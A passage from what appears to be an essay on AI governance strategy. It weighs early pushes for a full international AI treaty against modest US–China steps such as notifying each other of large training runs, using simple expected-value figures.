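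They have a better reason to object if the modest step replaces an early push for a full treaty. In the 10% case, pushing now is worth 0.111. Suppose instead that a modest agreement is worth 5% of a full treaty, is certain to succeed, and doesn't affect the later chance. Choosing it would be worth 0.125 in total, which is better than pushing now. If the agreement were worth only 2% of a full treaty, the total would be 0.098, and the push would be better. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the only danger that matters, and that notification rules do nothing to prevent it, would value the modest agreement at zero.

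Advocates can choose modest steps that lead towards a cap. For example, if the United States and China had to notify each other of large training runs, they would need to agree on how to measure a run, as they would for a cap. A promise to share best practices would not require that agreement. The two countries could also set a date for talks on limits, as the Vienna conference did.
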